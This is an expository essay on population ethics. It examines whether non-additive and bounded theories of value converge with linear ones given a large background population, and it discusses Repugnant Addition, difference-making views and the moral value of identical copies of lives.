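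Egalitarian views penalize gaps in welfare between people, but in a huge population they mostly converge with a form of prioritarianism, on which a person's contribution depends only on how badly off she is. A few new people hardly change the inequality in such a population, so each one's effect on it depends almost entirely on her own welfare. Suppose the penalty per person is a quarter of the average gap in welfare between two people picked at random, and everyone in the existing population has welfare 0. A new person at +10 adds 10 units of welfare and about 5 units of penalty, so she contributes about 5. A new person at −10 also adds about 5 units of penalty, so she contributes about −15. A unit of welfare thus counts about three times as much below zero as above it.

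Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, one of the theories Tarsney and Thomas studied, doesn't converge with any plausible additive theory. It lines people up from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks by the same proportion at every step. If enough background people have welfare 100, the theory implies that adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. The person at 1,000 comes after the whole background in the line, so her welfare gets almost no weight. If each weight is 99% of the one before, 1,135 background lives are enough. Tarsney and Thomas call a related implication crazy. A larger background just didn't make exponential saturation linear, but it makes this theory more extreme. A similar theory whose weights level off above zero does converge with total utilitarianism, as long as none of the people added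 are worse off than everyone in the background.

### How many lives are in the background?

The background must contain the same number of lives at each level of welfare on every option, but the individuals can differ. If our choice changes which mice are born next year but not how many there are or how well they live, those mice belong to the background.

Tarsney and Thomas begin by estimating past populations. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, roughly ten times the present population. At least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any one time. If a tenth of them die each year, a cautious assumption, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* assumes higher death rates and gets 6.6 × 10¹⁸ mammals and 5 × 10²²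 vertebrates.

These numbers are far larger than the present human population, but the future population could be larger still. Ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, would make 10¹⁷ lives over the next billion years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that there could be 10⁵² lives if humanity settles space and creates digital minds. Only a population beyond the Earth could be a large enough background for stakes of that size. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99% of them should therefore be out of reach, and their combined population would be larger than any that could descend from us. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this estimate than in their count of past animals.

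### Two ways to shrink the background

A defender of a non-additive theory could object that a mouse shouldn't count as much as a person. Tarsney and Thomas reply that unequal weights conflict with the ideal of giving everyone equal consideration, but their main reply is that the background stays large even with unequal weights. If each mammal counts as one fiftieth of a person, a weight the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests for mice, the background is still about 10¹⁶. If we weight mammals by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex, it falls to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. Even if we exclude animals, past humans outnumber living ones, and most choices affect only a few of the people now alive.

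That answer works better for small stakes than for large ones. A background population of 10¹³ is large enough for a choice that affects a city, but it is a ten-thousandth the size of the population of 10¹⁷ that might live on Earth in the future.

A more radical proposal is to ignore whatever we can't affect. An average utilitarian could try to maximise the average welfare of the lives in her causal future, the part of the universe that her actions could still influence. This would explain why the welfare of ancient humans seems irrelevant to present decisions. Tarsney and Thomas object that the proposal gives up the appealing idea that we should make the world as a whole better. It would be strange to do something that improves our causal future while making the world worse.

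The proposal can also create conflict between people with the same values. In an example that Tarsney and Thomas adapt from Wlodek Rabinowicz, an earlier agent, A, chooses between creating someone with welfare 0, who will be dead before a later agent, B, makes her choice, and someone with welfare −1, who will live after it. B then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6. Both agents try to maximise average welfare in their own causal futures. If A creates the person at 0, B can ignore that life and picks the one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 for A. If A creates the person at −1, B picks the three people at 5, because three good lives offset the bad one more than a single life at 6 would, and the average is 3.5 for both agents. So A creates the person at −1. Yet both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average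 of 3.75 for A and 5 for B.

The restriction also wouldn't remove the whole background. It would leave in the wild animals that will live in the next century, including at least 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates, because most of our choices barely change their number or welfare. An agent could ignore the background by valuing only the difference she makes, but she would then be adopting a different theory of what matters rather than a smaller estimate of the background.

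### What average utilitarianism implies about extinction

Additive theories can make human extinction enormously important because so many future lives are at stake. Average utilitarianism seems to avoid this, since the average stays the same whether a thousand or a trillion equally happy people exist. Tarsney and Thomas test this with an example in which ten billion people are alive now at welfare 1 and a possible future population of 10¹⁷ would have welfare 2. There is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent the future population from existing, and the background population has an average welfare of 0. They calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up for a small reduction in that risk.

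The table restates their results by asking what reduction in risk would justify a sacrifice of 2% of everyone's present welfare.

| Theory | Background lives | Reduction in risk that justifies the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 1 in 100 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 1 in 200,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, c = 0 | Any | 1 in a billion |

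With 10²⁰ background lives, average utilitarianism gives almost the same answer as the additive theory, and doubling the future population would double the importance of saving it. With only 10¹³, the average view isn't linear in the number of future lives, because the possible future population is much larger than the background. If those future people exist, they make up nearly everyone who ever lives and pull the average close to 2, whether there are 10¹⁷ of them or ten times as many. But even this smaller background makes extinction far more important than it would be in an empty universe, because it dilutes the effect of the present generation's sacrifice on the average, while the future population is still large enough to change the average greatly.

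All of these figures depend on future people being better off than the background population. If they were worse off, an average utilitarian would have just as strong a reason to prevent them from existing.

### Uncertainty about the background

The calculation also assumes that she knows how large the background is. Suppose she is 99% sure that it contains 10²⁰ lives but gives a 1% chance to 10¹³. The present generation's welfare affects the average about five million times as much in the smaller world, so that world dominates the comparison despite its low probability. With the other figures unchanged, she now requires a risk reduction of about 1 in 220,000, instead of 1 in a billion, to accept a 2% sacrifice. That is nearly what she would require if she were certain of the smaller background. Extinction is still very important to her, but the returns in the number of future lives are no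 longer close to linear. Tarsney and Thomas list uncertainty about the background among the questions they leave open.

*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives an extreme case of the problem. In it, Ava is an average utilitarian who gives a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only person who exists. Otherwise, she thinks, there are 10¹⁸ others. She can give a thousand others a thousand units of welfare each or take one unit for herself. Helping the others almost certainly does a million times as much good, raising the average by 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁸. But if only Ava exists, one unit for her raises the average by 1. Even at one-in-a-billion odds, that is an expected gain of 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the expected gain from helping, so as an average utilitarian she should take the unit for herself.

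Dismissing solipsism as too improbable to consider would not avoid the problem, because it also arises with ordinary hypotheses. The paper considers someone who is 99% confident that the universe will eventually contain 10⁵⁰ lives and 1% confident that it will contain 10²⁰. A given improvement in welfare then has 10²⁸ times as much weight in the smaller world, even after adjusting for the probabilities. Variable-value views are less vulnerable the later their population factor levels off. In the paper's example, the factor gives a very large population about a billion times the weight of a single person, which reduces the distortion by a factor of about a billion.

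A different rule for risk would avoid the problem. Thomas has suggested ranking gambles by expected total welfare divided by expected population size, which gives small worlds no extra weight. But this rule can rank a gamble above one that is certain to turn out better. Suppose the first gamble gives one person at 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nine people at 20 if it lands tails. The second gives nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second has the higher average welfare however the coin lands, but the rule scores it at 12 and the first at 19.

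### The return of the Repugnant Conclusion

Convergence brings back some of the implications that non-additive theories were meant to avoid. With a background of 10¹⁵ lives at welfare 0, average utilitarianism favours adding 20 trillion people at welfare 0.1 over adding ten billion at 100. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition: for any population of excellent lives, some background makes it better to add a larger number of lives barely worth living instead.

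A happier background produces a different problem. If the 10¹⁵ background lives have welfare 1, adding two trillion people at 0.1 lowers the average more than adding ten billion people at −100. An average utilitarian must then prefer adding the ten billion terrible lives to adding the two trillion mildly good ones. Additive theories with a positive critical level face a similar objection but avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Those with a critical level of zero or below avoid that objection but imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism, variable-value views and the natural egalitarian views are open to both objections, because their effective critical level changes with the background. Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge that Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson had already shown, for a broader range of theories, how hard it is to avoid Repugnant Addition.

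This dependence on the background also allows manipulation. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda Galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans can send messages to the Milky Way but can't otherwise affect it. They create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives of near-zero welfare and send proof. The average utilitarians now have to choose as if they were total utilitarians, which is what the Andromedans wanted. If average welfare was positive beforehand, the new animals have also made the universe worse by the average utilitarians' standard. Tarsney and Thomas find this unwelcome but don't think it weighs heavily against non-additive theories, since nearly every agent is open to some form of exploitation.

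## Does value depend on the whole universe, each universe, or the difference we make?

Hubinger's argument and the theorems of Tarsney and Thomas both apply a theory of value to everything that exists. But a person could give each universe its own value curve, give lives more weight in some places than in others, or apply the curve only to the lives she adds.

The table uses the earlier choice between 4 billion happy lives for certain and an even chance of 10 billion or none. The calculations use square-root returns and a million universes with 10¹⁵ background lives in total, none of them in ours. U is the number of universes, and the last column shows how many lives for certain would be exactly as good as the gamble.

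| What the square root is applied to | Value of adding n lives | Sure number as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| The total | √(N + n) − √N | 5.00 billion |
| The average number per universe | (√(N + n) − √N)/√U | 5.00 billion |
| Each universe separately, with the results added up | √n | 2.50 billion |
| The difference she makes | √n | 2.50 billion |

### A curve for each universe

Someone might try to escape Hubinger's conclusion by caring about happy lives per universe, which he likened to caring about them per acre.

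If "per universe" refers to an average, a smooth curve is still almost straight over the range one person can affect, because her choices change the average over a million universes even less than they change the total. Averaging even helps straighten a curve that saturates exponentially, which a larger background couldn't do. If utility levels off at a scale of 5 billion lives per universe, and there are a million universes, it levels off at a scale of 5 × 10¹⁵ lives in total.

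To stay cautious, she has to apply the curve to each universe separately and add up the results. The lives in other universes then contribute the same amount whatever she does, so her choice depends only on her own universe.

Applying diminishing returns to each universe separately is odd in the same way as applying them to each acre. If value grows as the square root of the number of happy people on each acre, four happy people on one acre have a value of 2. Giving each of them their own acre raises the value to 4, even if their lives are otherwise the same. Likewise, someone with a square-root curve for each universe prefers 4 billion happy lives in each of two universes to 10 billion in one and none in the other, giving up 2 billion happy lives for a more even spread.

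She makes the same sacrifice across Everett branches if a quantum event decides the gamble. The gamble then produces 10 billion happy lives in half of the branches, by weight, and none in the rest, for an average of 5 billion per branch. If she takes the sure 4 billion instead, she lowers the number of happy lives across all the branches by a fifth.

Her view also depends on where one universe ends and another begins. Suppose two regions that she took for separate universes turned out to be distant parts of the same space. With lives counted in billions, the total value of 4 billion lives in each would fall from √4 + √4 = 4 to √8 ≈ 2.83. Everett branches are hard to count because they separate gradually and have no definite number, so physicists give them weights instead.

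Even a clear boundary might leave her with nearly linear returns. Tarsney and Thomas think our own universe may contain many civilisations beyond our reach. If it does, those civilisations' populations are a large background within a single universe. The per-universe view therefore supports caution only if such civilisations are rare or if "universe" means something smaller, such as the region we can affect.

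### Two Earths and a quantum coin

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, replied to Hubinger that distance in space and separation between quantum branches feel different to him. He imagined two identical copies of Earth in our galaxy, one of which will instantly disintegrate. He would be much less sad about losing that copy than about a quantum coin flip that destroys the Earth if it lands heads.

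A count of lives doesn't support this reaction. If one of the two Earths disappears, 8 billion people are lost in every branch, whereas the coin kills 8 billion in only half of the branches, so by weight it destroys half as many lives.

A separate curve for each branch gives the opposite result. If one Earth in a branch has a value of 1, a square-root curve gives two Earths a value of 1.41. Losing one of the two reduces value by 0.41, while the coin reduces it by 0.5 on average. The gap is small, yet Dai would be "much less sad", which suggests a curve that flattens faster, or a belief that the second Earth added little because it was an exact copy.

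The comparison is fairer if both cases start with two Earths. One option destroys one Earth, and the other uses a quantum coin to destroy both or neither. Each destroys one Earth on average, so someone who counts lives across branches is indifferent. But if the value of each branch is the square root of the number of Earths left in it, the first option leaves a value of 1 and the second leaves 0.71 on average. A person who strongly prefers the first option cares about how lives are distributed over branches as well as how many there are.

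She might justify this by saying that two Earths in one branch can affect each other but two branches cannot. But the same reasoning would require a separate curve for each region of space that is too far from the others to affect them. Or she might want every branch to contain at least one civilisation. That preference would support a curve for each branch, but the preference itself needs a justification.

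The feeling may also come from something other than the value of happy lives. Dai described it as an intuition about "identical copy immortality", the idea that a person survives if an exact copy does. When one of two Earths vanishes, everyone on it still has a copy in every branch, but after the coin flip, copies survive in only half of the branches. Doubt about whether there are multiple branches could also contribute. If there is only one history, the coin flip has an even chance of ending humanity, while losing one Earth is certain to leave the other.

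Hubinger saw no reason to treat the two kinds of separation differently if the diversity of the lives is the same. Dai wasn't sure his intuition was correct, but he was unwilling to assume it was wrong.

### Weights based on descriptions

A person could also count every life in the multiverse but give some lives more weight than others. In reply to Hubinger, the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that many proposals for dealing with infinite populations look a bit like per-universe value. His example was UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption").

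UDASSA weights an observer by the length of the shortest computer program that picks her out from everything that exists. If that program has L bits, her weight is 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. In the standard way of writing such programs, the weights add up to at most 1, even if there are infinitely many observers.

The program has to specify a universe and then locate someone in it. Finnveden noted that locating a person is easier if they are alone, because the program can describe how to recognise a human and search until it finds one. If many humans live there, the search finds all of them, so the program also needs the person's exact position or another distinguishing feature. A lone human in a big universe may therefore weigh more than a human in a crowd.

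The effect on returns depends on the lengths of these descriptions. Suppose that, once the universe is specified, describing how to recognise a human takes 30 bits and giving a position directly takes 40, though realistic programs would be much longer. A lone human then has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, leaving out the bits for the universe itself. In a crowd of 1,024, the program needs 10 more bits to pick out one human, so each has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ and together they weigh as much as the lone human. In a larger crowd, giving the position directly is shorter, and each further person adds 2⁻⁴⁰. Returns are therefore flat up to 1,024 people and linear after that.

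Hubinger accepted that UDASSA might have a small effect of this kind but doubted that it would change his conclusion. He also thought that specifying a place in space is about as hard as specifying a branch. It takes one bit to say which of two equally large regions someone is in, and one bit to give the result of a quantum coin flip, which supports treating the two alike. But whether the effect is small depends on how many more bits it takes to specify a position than to describe a human. If it takes 100 more, returns stay flat up to about 10³⁰ people, and adding people below that number only divides the same weight among more of them. Nobody knows these lengths, and no general method can calculate the shortest program for a given output. Finnveden said he didn't really know how to reason about the question.

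### A limit on humanity's contribution

The remaining option is to apply the curve to the local change. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers such views while asking how hard it is to reach a future with most of the value humanity could achieve. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go. A future is mostly great if its value is above 0.5, meaning it is better than a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

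They call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range. Their test assumes that humanity survives and that people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes. A view is fussy if it implies that, under these assumptions, the chance of a mostly-great future is very low, such as below 1%.

One of their examples is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy and free people live in our solar system at any time. On a view that is linear in resources, this future is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible one, and therefore isn't mostly great. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. On linear views, value also depends heavily on how people use those resources,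 since the best uses may produce far more value than nearly all others.

A linear view therefore ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to take the gamble, but they find the ranking itself counterintuitive, which is one reason to think that value has an upper limit.

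They argue that a limit on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. This is Hubinger's argument applied to the future of humanity, with a vast number of other civilisations as the background. Like his, it works if value approaches the limit slowly enough, but not if value saturates exponentially on a small scale.

An easygoing view therefore needs a limit on the value of the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, the value of what happens inside the bubble doesn't depend on how many other bubbles there are. The limit also has to be low enough for humanity to get close to it. Suppose a contribution of x has a value of x/(1 + x), where x = 1 is one common-sense utopia. Then one common-sense utopia is halfway to the limit, and nine are 90% of the way. If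 the formula were x/(10³⁰ + x) instead, value would still rise almost linearly even for a civilisation around all 10²² stars within reach.

### Adding up good and bad

Any real future would contain both good and bad things, and a bounded view has to combine them. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve to the result. Separate aggregation applies a curve to each and then adds the two values.

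Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. As an illustration, we can give x units of good a value of x/(1 + x) and x units of bad a value of −x/(1 + x).

| Future | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Joint aggregation favours the first future and separate aggregation favours the second. The difference becomes extreme at larger scales. Suppose a civilisation fills 10²² star systems with good things, except for one system that is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The good is then worth almost exactly 1 and the bad is worth −0.5, so on separate aggregation the future just fails to be mostly great. The world's present wealth is about $400 trillion, and the same fraction of it would be four millionths of a cent.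 Separate aggregation therefore makes a view that is easygoing about good things extremely fussy about bad ones.

Joint aggregation avoids this but leads to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. If a million galaxies of good exactly balance a million galaxies of bad, the total is 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises it to 0.5. It is hard to believe that such a small addition to two million galaxies could take the future halfway to the best possible value. (A variable-value view of humanity's own population would avoid this problem, but it would not be separable.)

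On separate aggregation with a lower limit on value, adding a tiny amount of good could improve a world that is already nearly as bad as possible, however much suffering is added with it. Without a meaningful lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view may favour extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the only plausibly easygoing views combine joint aggregation with low limits on the value of the difference humanity makes, and they consider these views implausible.

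### Preferring the worse gamble

Difference-making views also face an objection that doesn't depend on how they combine good and bad. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that risk aversion about one's own difference conflicts with benevolence, the desire that the world be better. They show this with a coin flip. In the version below, the numbers are billions of happy lives, and the coin also determines how many exist if the agent does nothing.

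| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Total if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Total if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| Total if she chooses B | 10 | 22 |
| Lives that A adds | 10 | 10 |
| Lives that B adds | 0 | 22 |

A gives an even chance of 10 or 20 billion lives in total, and B gives an even chance of 10 or 22 billion. B stochastically dominates A, which means that B is at least as likely as A to reach any given number of lives, and more likely to reach some numbers. Anyone who wants there to be more happy lives should choose B, whether their returns to the total are linear, diminishing or increasing.

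But suppose she applies a square root to the difference she makes. A is then worth √10 = 3.16 and B is worth half of √22, or 2.35, so she chooses A. She would keep choosing A until B's total on tails reached 40 billion. A guarantees that she makes a difference, and she ignores that B helps most when the world would otherwise be empty. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, a limit on the value of one's difference is a form of risk aversion, so the objection applies to bounded views too.

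A person with linear returns to the difference she makes avoids this objection. The expected total is the expected background plus the expected difference, so maximising the expected difference also maximises the expected total. Only linear returns avoid the objection in every such case. If B's total on tails were 20 billion, A and B would give the same chances of the same totals, so she should be indifferent between them. If f is her value function for differences, this requires 2f(10) = f(0) + f(20), which puts f(10) halfway between f(0) and f(20). Changing the numbers in the example gives the same requirement for any three evenly spaced differences, and a continuous function can meet all these requirements only if it is a straight line.

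Greaves and colleagues give another example, in which two people, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm as bad as losing a tenth of a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both people choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. With a square-root function, the safe project is worth √1.9 ≈ 1.38 to each of them and the risky one is worth 1, so both choose the safe project. Together they achieve the equivalent of 3.8 lives saved, although the two risky projects were certain to save 4.

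Rio and Renzo could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together. Similarly, all human beings could avoid it by caring about the difference humanity makes. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at any particular size, since two distant civilisations could be in the same position as Rio and Renzo. If the group grows to include every agent, the view comes close to ordinary concern for the whole world.

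### Can difference-making be defended?

A practical defence is that people usually know much more about what they can change than about the total. A donor to a malaria charity can estimate how many lives her gift will save, but not how many happy lives the universe contains. She might therefore be cautious about the difference she makes as a rule of thumb, even though she cares only about the total.

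This works if her effect is independent of the background and A's worst result is better than B's worst result, because B then can't stochastically dominate A. In the coin example, her effect depended on the background, since B added lives only when there would otherwise have been none. Even when the rule avoids dominated choices, it may not be the best way to increase the total.

Another defence is that making a difference matters in itself. If a funder moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects, while thinking there was only a 1% chance that insects are sentient, people might object that her money was almost certainly doing nothing. They may think that actually causing an improvement matters morally, or that it would be tragic for humanity as a whole to waste its efforts. They have no personal stake in her achievements, so their objection isn't just a wish to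 be the hero.

Greaves and colleagues allow that there may be moral reasons other than benevolence. They suspect that many people with difference-making preferences want a more meaningful life. But they argue that if someone hopes to find meaning in being benevolent, it makes little sense to seek it through preferences that conflict with benevolence.

We can also change the theory so that it never recommends a stochastically dominated option. We sort each option's totals from worst to best and compare them in that order, instead of comparing totals for the same result of the coin. The sorted totals are 0 and 10 if she does nothing, 10 and 20 if she chooses A, and 10 and 22 if she chooses B. The differences from doing nothing are now 10 and 10 for A and 10 and 12 for B, so she chooses B.

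With this change, however, uncertainty about the background can bring back nearly linear returns. Suppose every background from 0 to 10¹⁵ happy lives is equally likely, and she again chooses between 4 billion lives for certain and an even chance of 10 billion. The sure option raises each sorted total by 4 billion. The gamble raises nearly all of them by 5 billion, because it mixes, in equal parts, cases where she adds 10 billion and cases where she adds nothing. She therefore takes the gamble even with a square-root function for the difference. Under the repaired view, she is cautious only if she is fairly sure how many other happy lives there are.

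Someone undecided between linear and bounded views also needs a way to weigh them against each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who is equally confident in three views, one unbounded and two bounded. If all three set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, common-sense utopia might be worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is 0.533, so she would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 54% chance of the best feasible future, but not for a 53% chance.

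But this method makes the influence of each view depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight, even in choices whose effects were no larger than before. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this absurd. On the methods they find more plausible, more is at stake on the unbounded view in the choice between extinction and the best feasible future, so that view has more influence than a person's confidence in it alone would suggest.

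## What does fungibility require, and do identical copies violate it?

Hubinger counts happy lives regardless of who lives them or how similar they are. Someone might object that an exact copy of a life adds less value than a new life, or that no person can replace another. These objections need separate answers, because only the one about copies affects whether returns are linear.

### Three claims about equally good lives

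Suppose that a group of lives are all equally happy. Calling them fungible combines three claims. The replacement claim is that swapping one life for another that is equally similar to the rest doesn't change the world's value. The likeness claim is that it doesn't matter how similar the lives are, so a billion runs of one life are as good as a billion different lives. The number claim is that lives affect a world's value only through their number. The number claim implies the other two.

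Hubinger assumes the number claim, but his argument doesn't need all of it. Suppose a person rejects the replacement claim and counts each compatriot as 2 and each foreigner as 1. Against a vast background, her returns to further compatriots are still nearly linear. Lives can have different weights, as long as the weight of one life doesn't depend on which others exist.

Without the likeness claim, a life's weight depends on which other lives exist. If repeating a life adds no value, ten billion runs of one life are worth no more than a single run. Hubinger's reasoning would then support linear returns to distinct lives, and doubling the number of lives by copying them would add no value.

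### One simulation for certain, or a 1% chance of a hundred

Wei Dai's 2009 post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests the likeness claim with a story. A powerful being tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the real universe. The copies can't affect one another. They all started from the same deterministic code and data, and they will almost certainly stay in step until the universe ends. But the organisation that maintains the servers has nearly run out of money, and it has two options:

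- Under A, it shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one running until the universe ends.
- Under B, it bets its remaining money at odds of 99 to 1. If it wins, it keeps all 100 copies running. If it loses, it has to shut them all down.

Under both options, one copy survives on average, and each copy has a 1% chance of surviving. The organisation follows a version of utilitarianism and is indifferent, so the being lets you choose. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too.

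He attributes this preference to the intuition that extra copies of him add little value, and that destroying some of them takes little away if at least one survives. He later described this intuition to Hubinger as "identical copy immortality", a name that comes from quantum immortality, the idea that a person survives as long as she lives on in some Everett branch. He thinks the same intuition explains why people find little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

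Utilitarianism, as Dai describes it, values each individual independently of the others and then adds up the values. Because each is valued separately, identical copies all receive full value. Dai came to the case by comparing this with expected utility theory, which values each possible outcome of a gamble independently. He asked whether individuals should be valued independently too, and the simulations suggested to him that they should not.

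Preferring A doesn't by itself show that copies count for less, because someone who counts every copy equally but has diminishing returns to the number of copies also prefers A. One commenter on the post gave risk aversion as his reason. Another replied that risk aversion about simulations, unlike risk aversion about money, would still need an explanation.

The strength of the preference is more informative. The table shows what chance of winning its bet the organisation would need for B to be as good as A.

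| Value of k running copies | Break-even chance of winning |
|---|---|
| k (every copy counts fully) | 1% |
| √k (diminishing returns, no background) | 10% |
| 1 for the first copy and 0.01 for each further one | 50% |
| 1, however many copies there are | 100% |

Dai's intuition that extra copies add little roughly matches the third row. If the person with square-root returns counts a vast background of other lives, her break-even chance also falls to about 1%. So if she believes in such a background, ordinary caution can't explain why she would still want a 50% chance of winning before accepting B.

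Someone who is unsure about copies may also choose A. Several commenters pointed out that A provides identical copy immortality without requiring her to give anything up, so it is worth taking even if she is 99% confident that such immortality is meaningless. But this preference for A is very weak. Someone who is 99% confident that every copy counts fully, and 1% confident that extra copies are worthless, switches to B once the chance of winning passes 1.01%.

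Thirteen years after the post appeared, another commenter thought B was obviously right. He found killing 99 copies for certain more horrible than a gamble that might save everyone, and thought it nobler for the copies to take the risk together. The expected number of copies lost is 99 under both options, so counting copies doesn't explain his preference any more than it explains Dai's, which is the opposite.

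### Fifty copies that are safe anyway

One commenter defended indifference between A and B. He argued that the intuition in favour of A evolved in an environment where nobody could copy a person, so it isn't clear how far to trust it here. He also suggested that indifference might seem more reasonable if someone with more money were running another 50 copies that were certain to survive.

With the extra copies, A leaves 51 and B leaves either 150 or 50. A person who counts every copy fully is indifferent, as she was before. For a person with square-root returns and no other background, A used to be ten times as good as B and is now about 1.4 times as good. A person who thinks extra copies are worthless is also indifferent, because at least one copy remains whatever happens. Indifference here is therefore equally good evidence for linear returns and for the view that extra copies are worthless.

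The commenter's third option, C, can distinguish valuing extra copies from thinking them worthless. In C, the organisation turns off all 100 servers and spends the money on having a good time. If 50 copies are safe elsewhere, anyone who cares enough about the fifty-first prefers A to C. Someone who thinks extra copies are worthless prefers C, because the money at least buys something. The commenter said he still preferred A and B to C, and concluded that indifference between A and B is "counterintuitive but not wrong".

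The commenter's answer supports linear returns only if he would still give it if the story explicitly included the 50 safe copies. In Dai's version, C destroys every known copy of the human world, which is a reason to reject C whatever one thinks about duplicates. The commenter believed that other copies survive somewhere in the multiverse anyway, but a reader who doubts this could share his dislike of C without valuing extra copies.

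### Copies without gambles

We can also compare populations without risk. Another comment on Dai's post describes nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, all equally happy. If eight of the ten have to die, the commenter would sacrifice eight Bobs rather than choose at random, so that one Bob and Alice survive. Two people survive either way, so diminishing returns to the number of lives can't explain the choice. The preference for variety might still only break ties. It would do more than that if we would rather save one Bob and Alice than three Bobs, because we would be giving up a life to have two different people survive.

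Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, considers the choice on a larger scale. He supposes that we can run a human life as software and that such a life is as valuable as an ordinary one. He asks whether we should run one life, Alice's, N times or run the lives of N different people once each. Alice's runs could happen at the same time on separate computers or one after another on the same computer. To exclude side effects, Kent isolates the computers from the outside world and gives Alice a simulated environment rich enough for a good life. Any random events come from a list prepared in advance, so every run is exactly the same.

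The answer would matter in practice because copying software is probably much cheaper than scanning another brain. Suppose a scan costs 100 units and running a life costs 1. With a budget of 1,000, we could scan Alice and run her life 900 times, or scan nine people and run each life once. Copying Alice achieves 100 times as much if every run counts fully, but only a ninth as much if repetitions count for nothing.

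### Do two identical brains have one experience or two?

Part of the disagreement is about whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or a single experience with two physical bases. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He leaves aside whether there are also two persons.

If Unification is true, Dai can prefer A without giving up fungibility. Suppose we value lives as people experience them. The 100 simulations then contain the same lives as one simulation, so A saves all of them for certain and B has a 1% chance of saving them. Even someone with linear returns would then strongly prefer A. If Duplication is true, the extra simulations do contain extra lives, and giving those lives less weight means rejecting the likeness claim. Dai asked whether a partial belief in Unification explains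 his whole preference, or whether he also thinks that two identical streams of experience aren't twice as valuable as one.

Bostrom's first argument for Duplication is about pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no further pain, and torturing someone would do no harm if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched. The example is also a problem for people who accept Duplication but ignore extra copies when adding up value, unless they ignore only the happy ones. Some people accept the consequence, including the commenter who described Bob and Alice, who thinks that 50 copies of a mind under torture are no worse than one.

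Bostrom next argues that if the universe is infinite, random processes almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification is true, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure that wouldn't have existed anyway.

A related argument is that Unification would make some measurements useless as evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some observers get a reading of 3.1 by mistake, but they are very rare if the true figure is 2.7. That is why a reading of 2.7 is evidence for that temperature. On Unification, each possible experience exists only once, however many observers have it. Experiences of reading 3.1 would then be as common as experiences of reading 2.7, so the measurement would give us no evidence about the temperature.

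Unification also makes a person's consciousness depend on events that can't affect her. Her brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never existed anywhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that some brain in a distant galaxy has already been in. That other brain might have existed millions of years ago, so the same problem arises for Kent's successive runs.

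On the other side, Bostrom found only the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines that you and a duplicate lie unconscious while someone exchanges your bodies piece by piece. You don't seem to change places with the duplicate at any step, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever body we decide to call yours.

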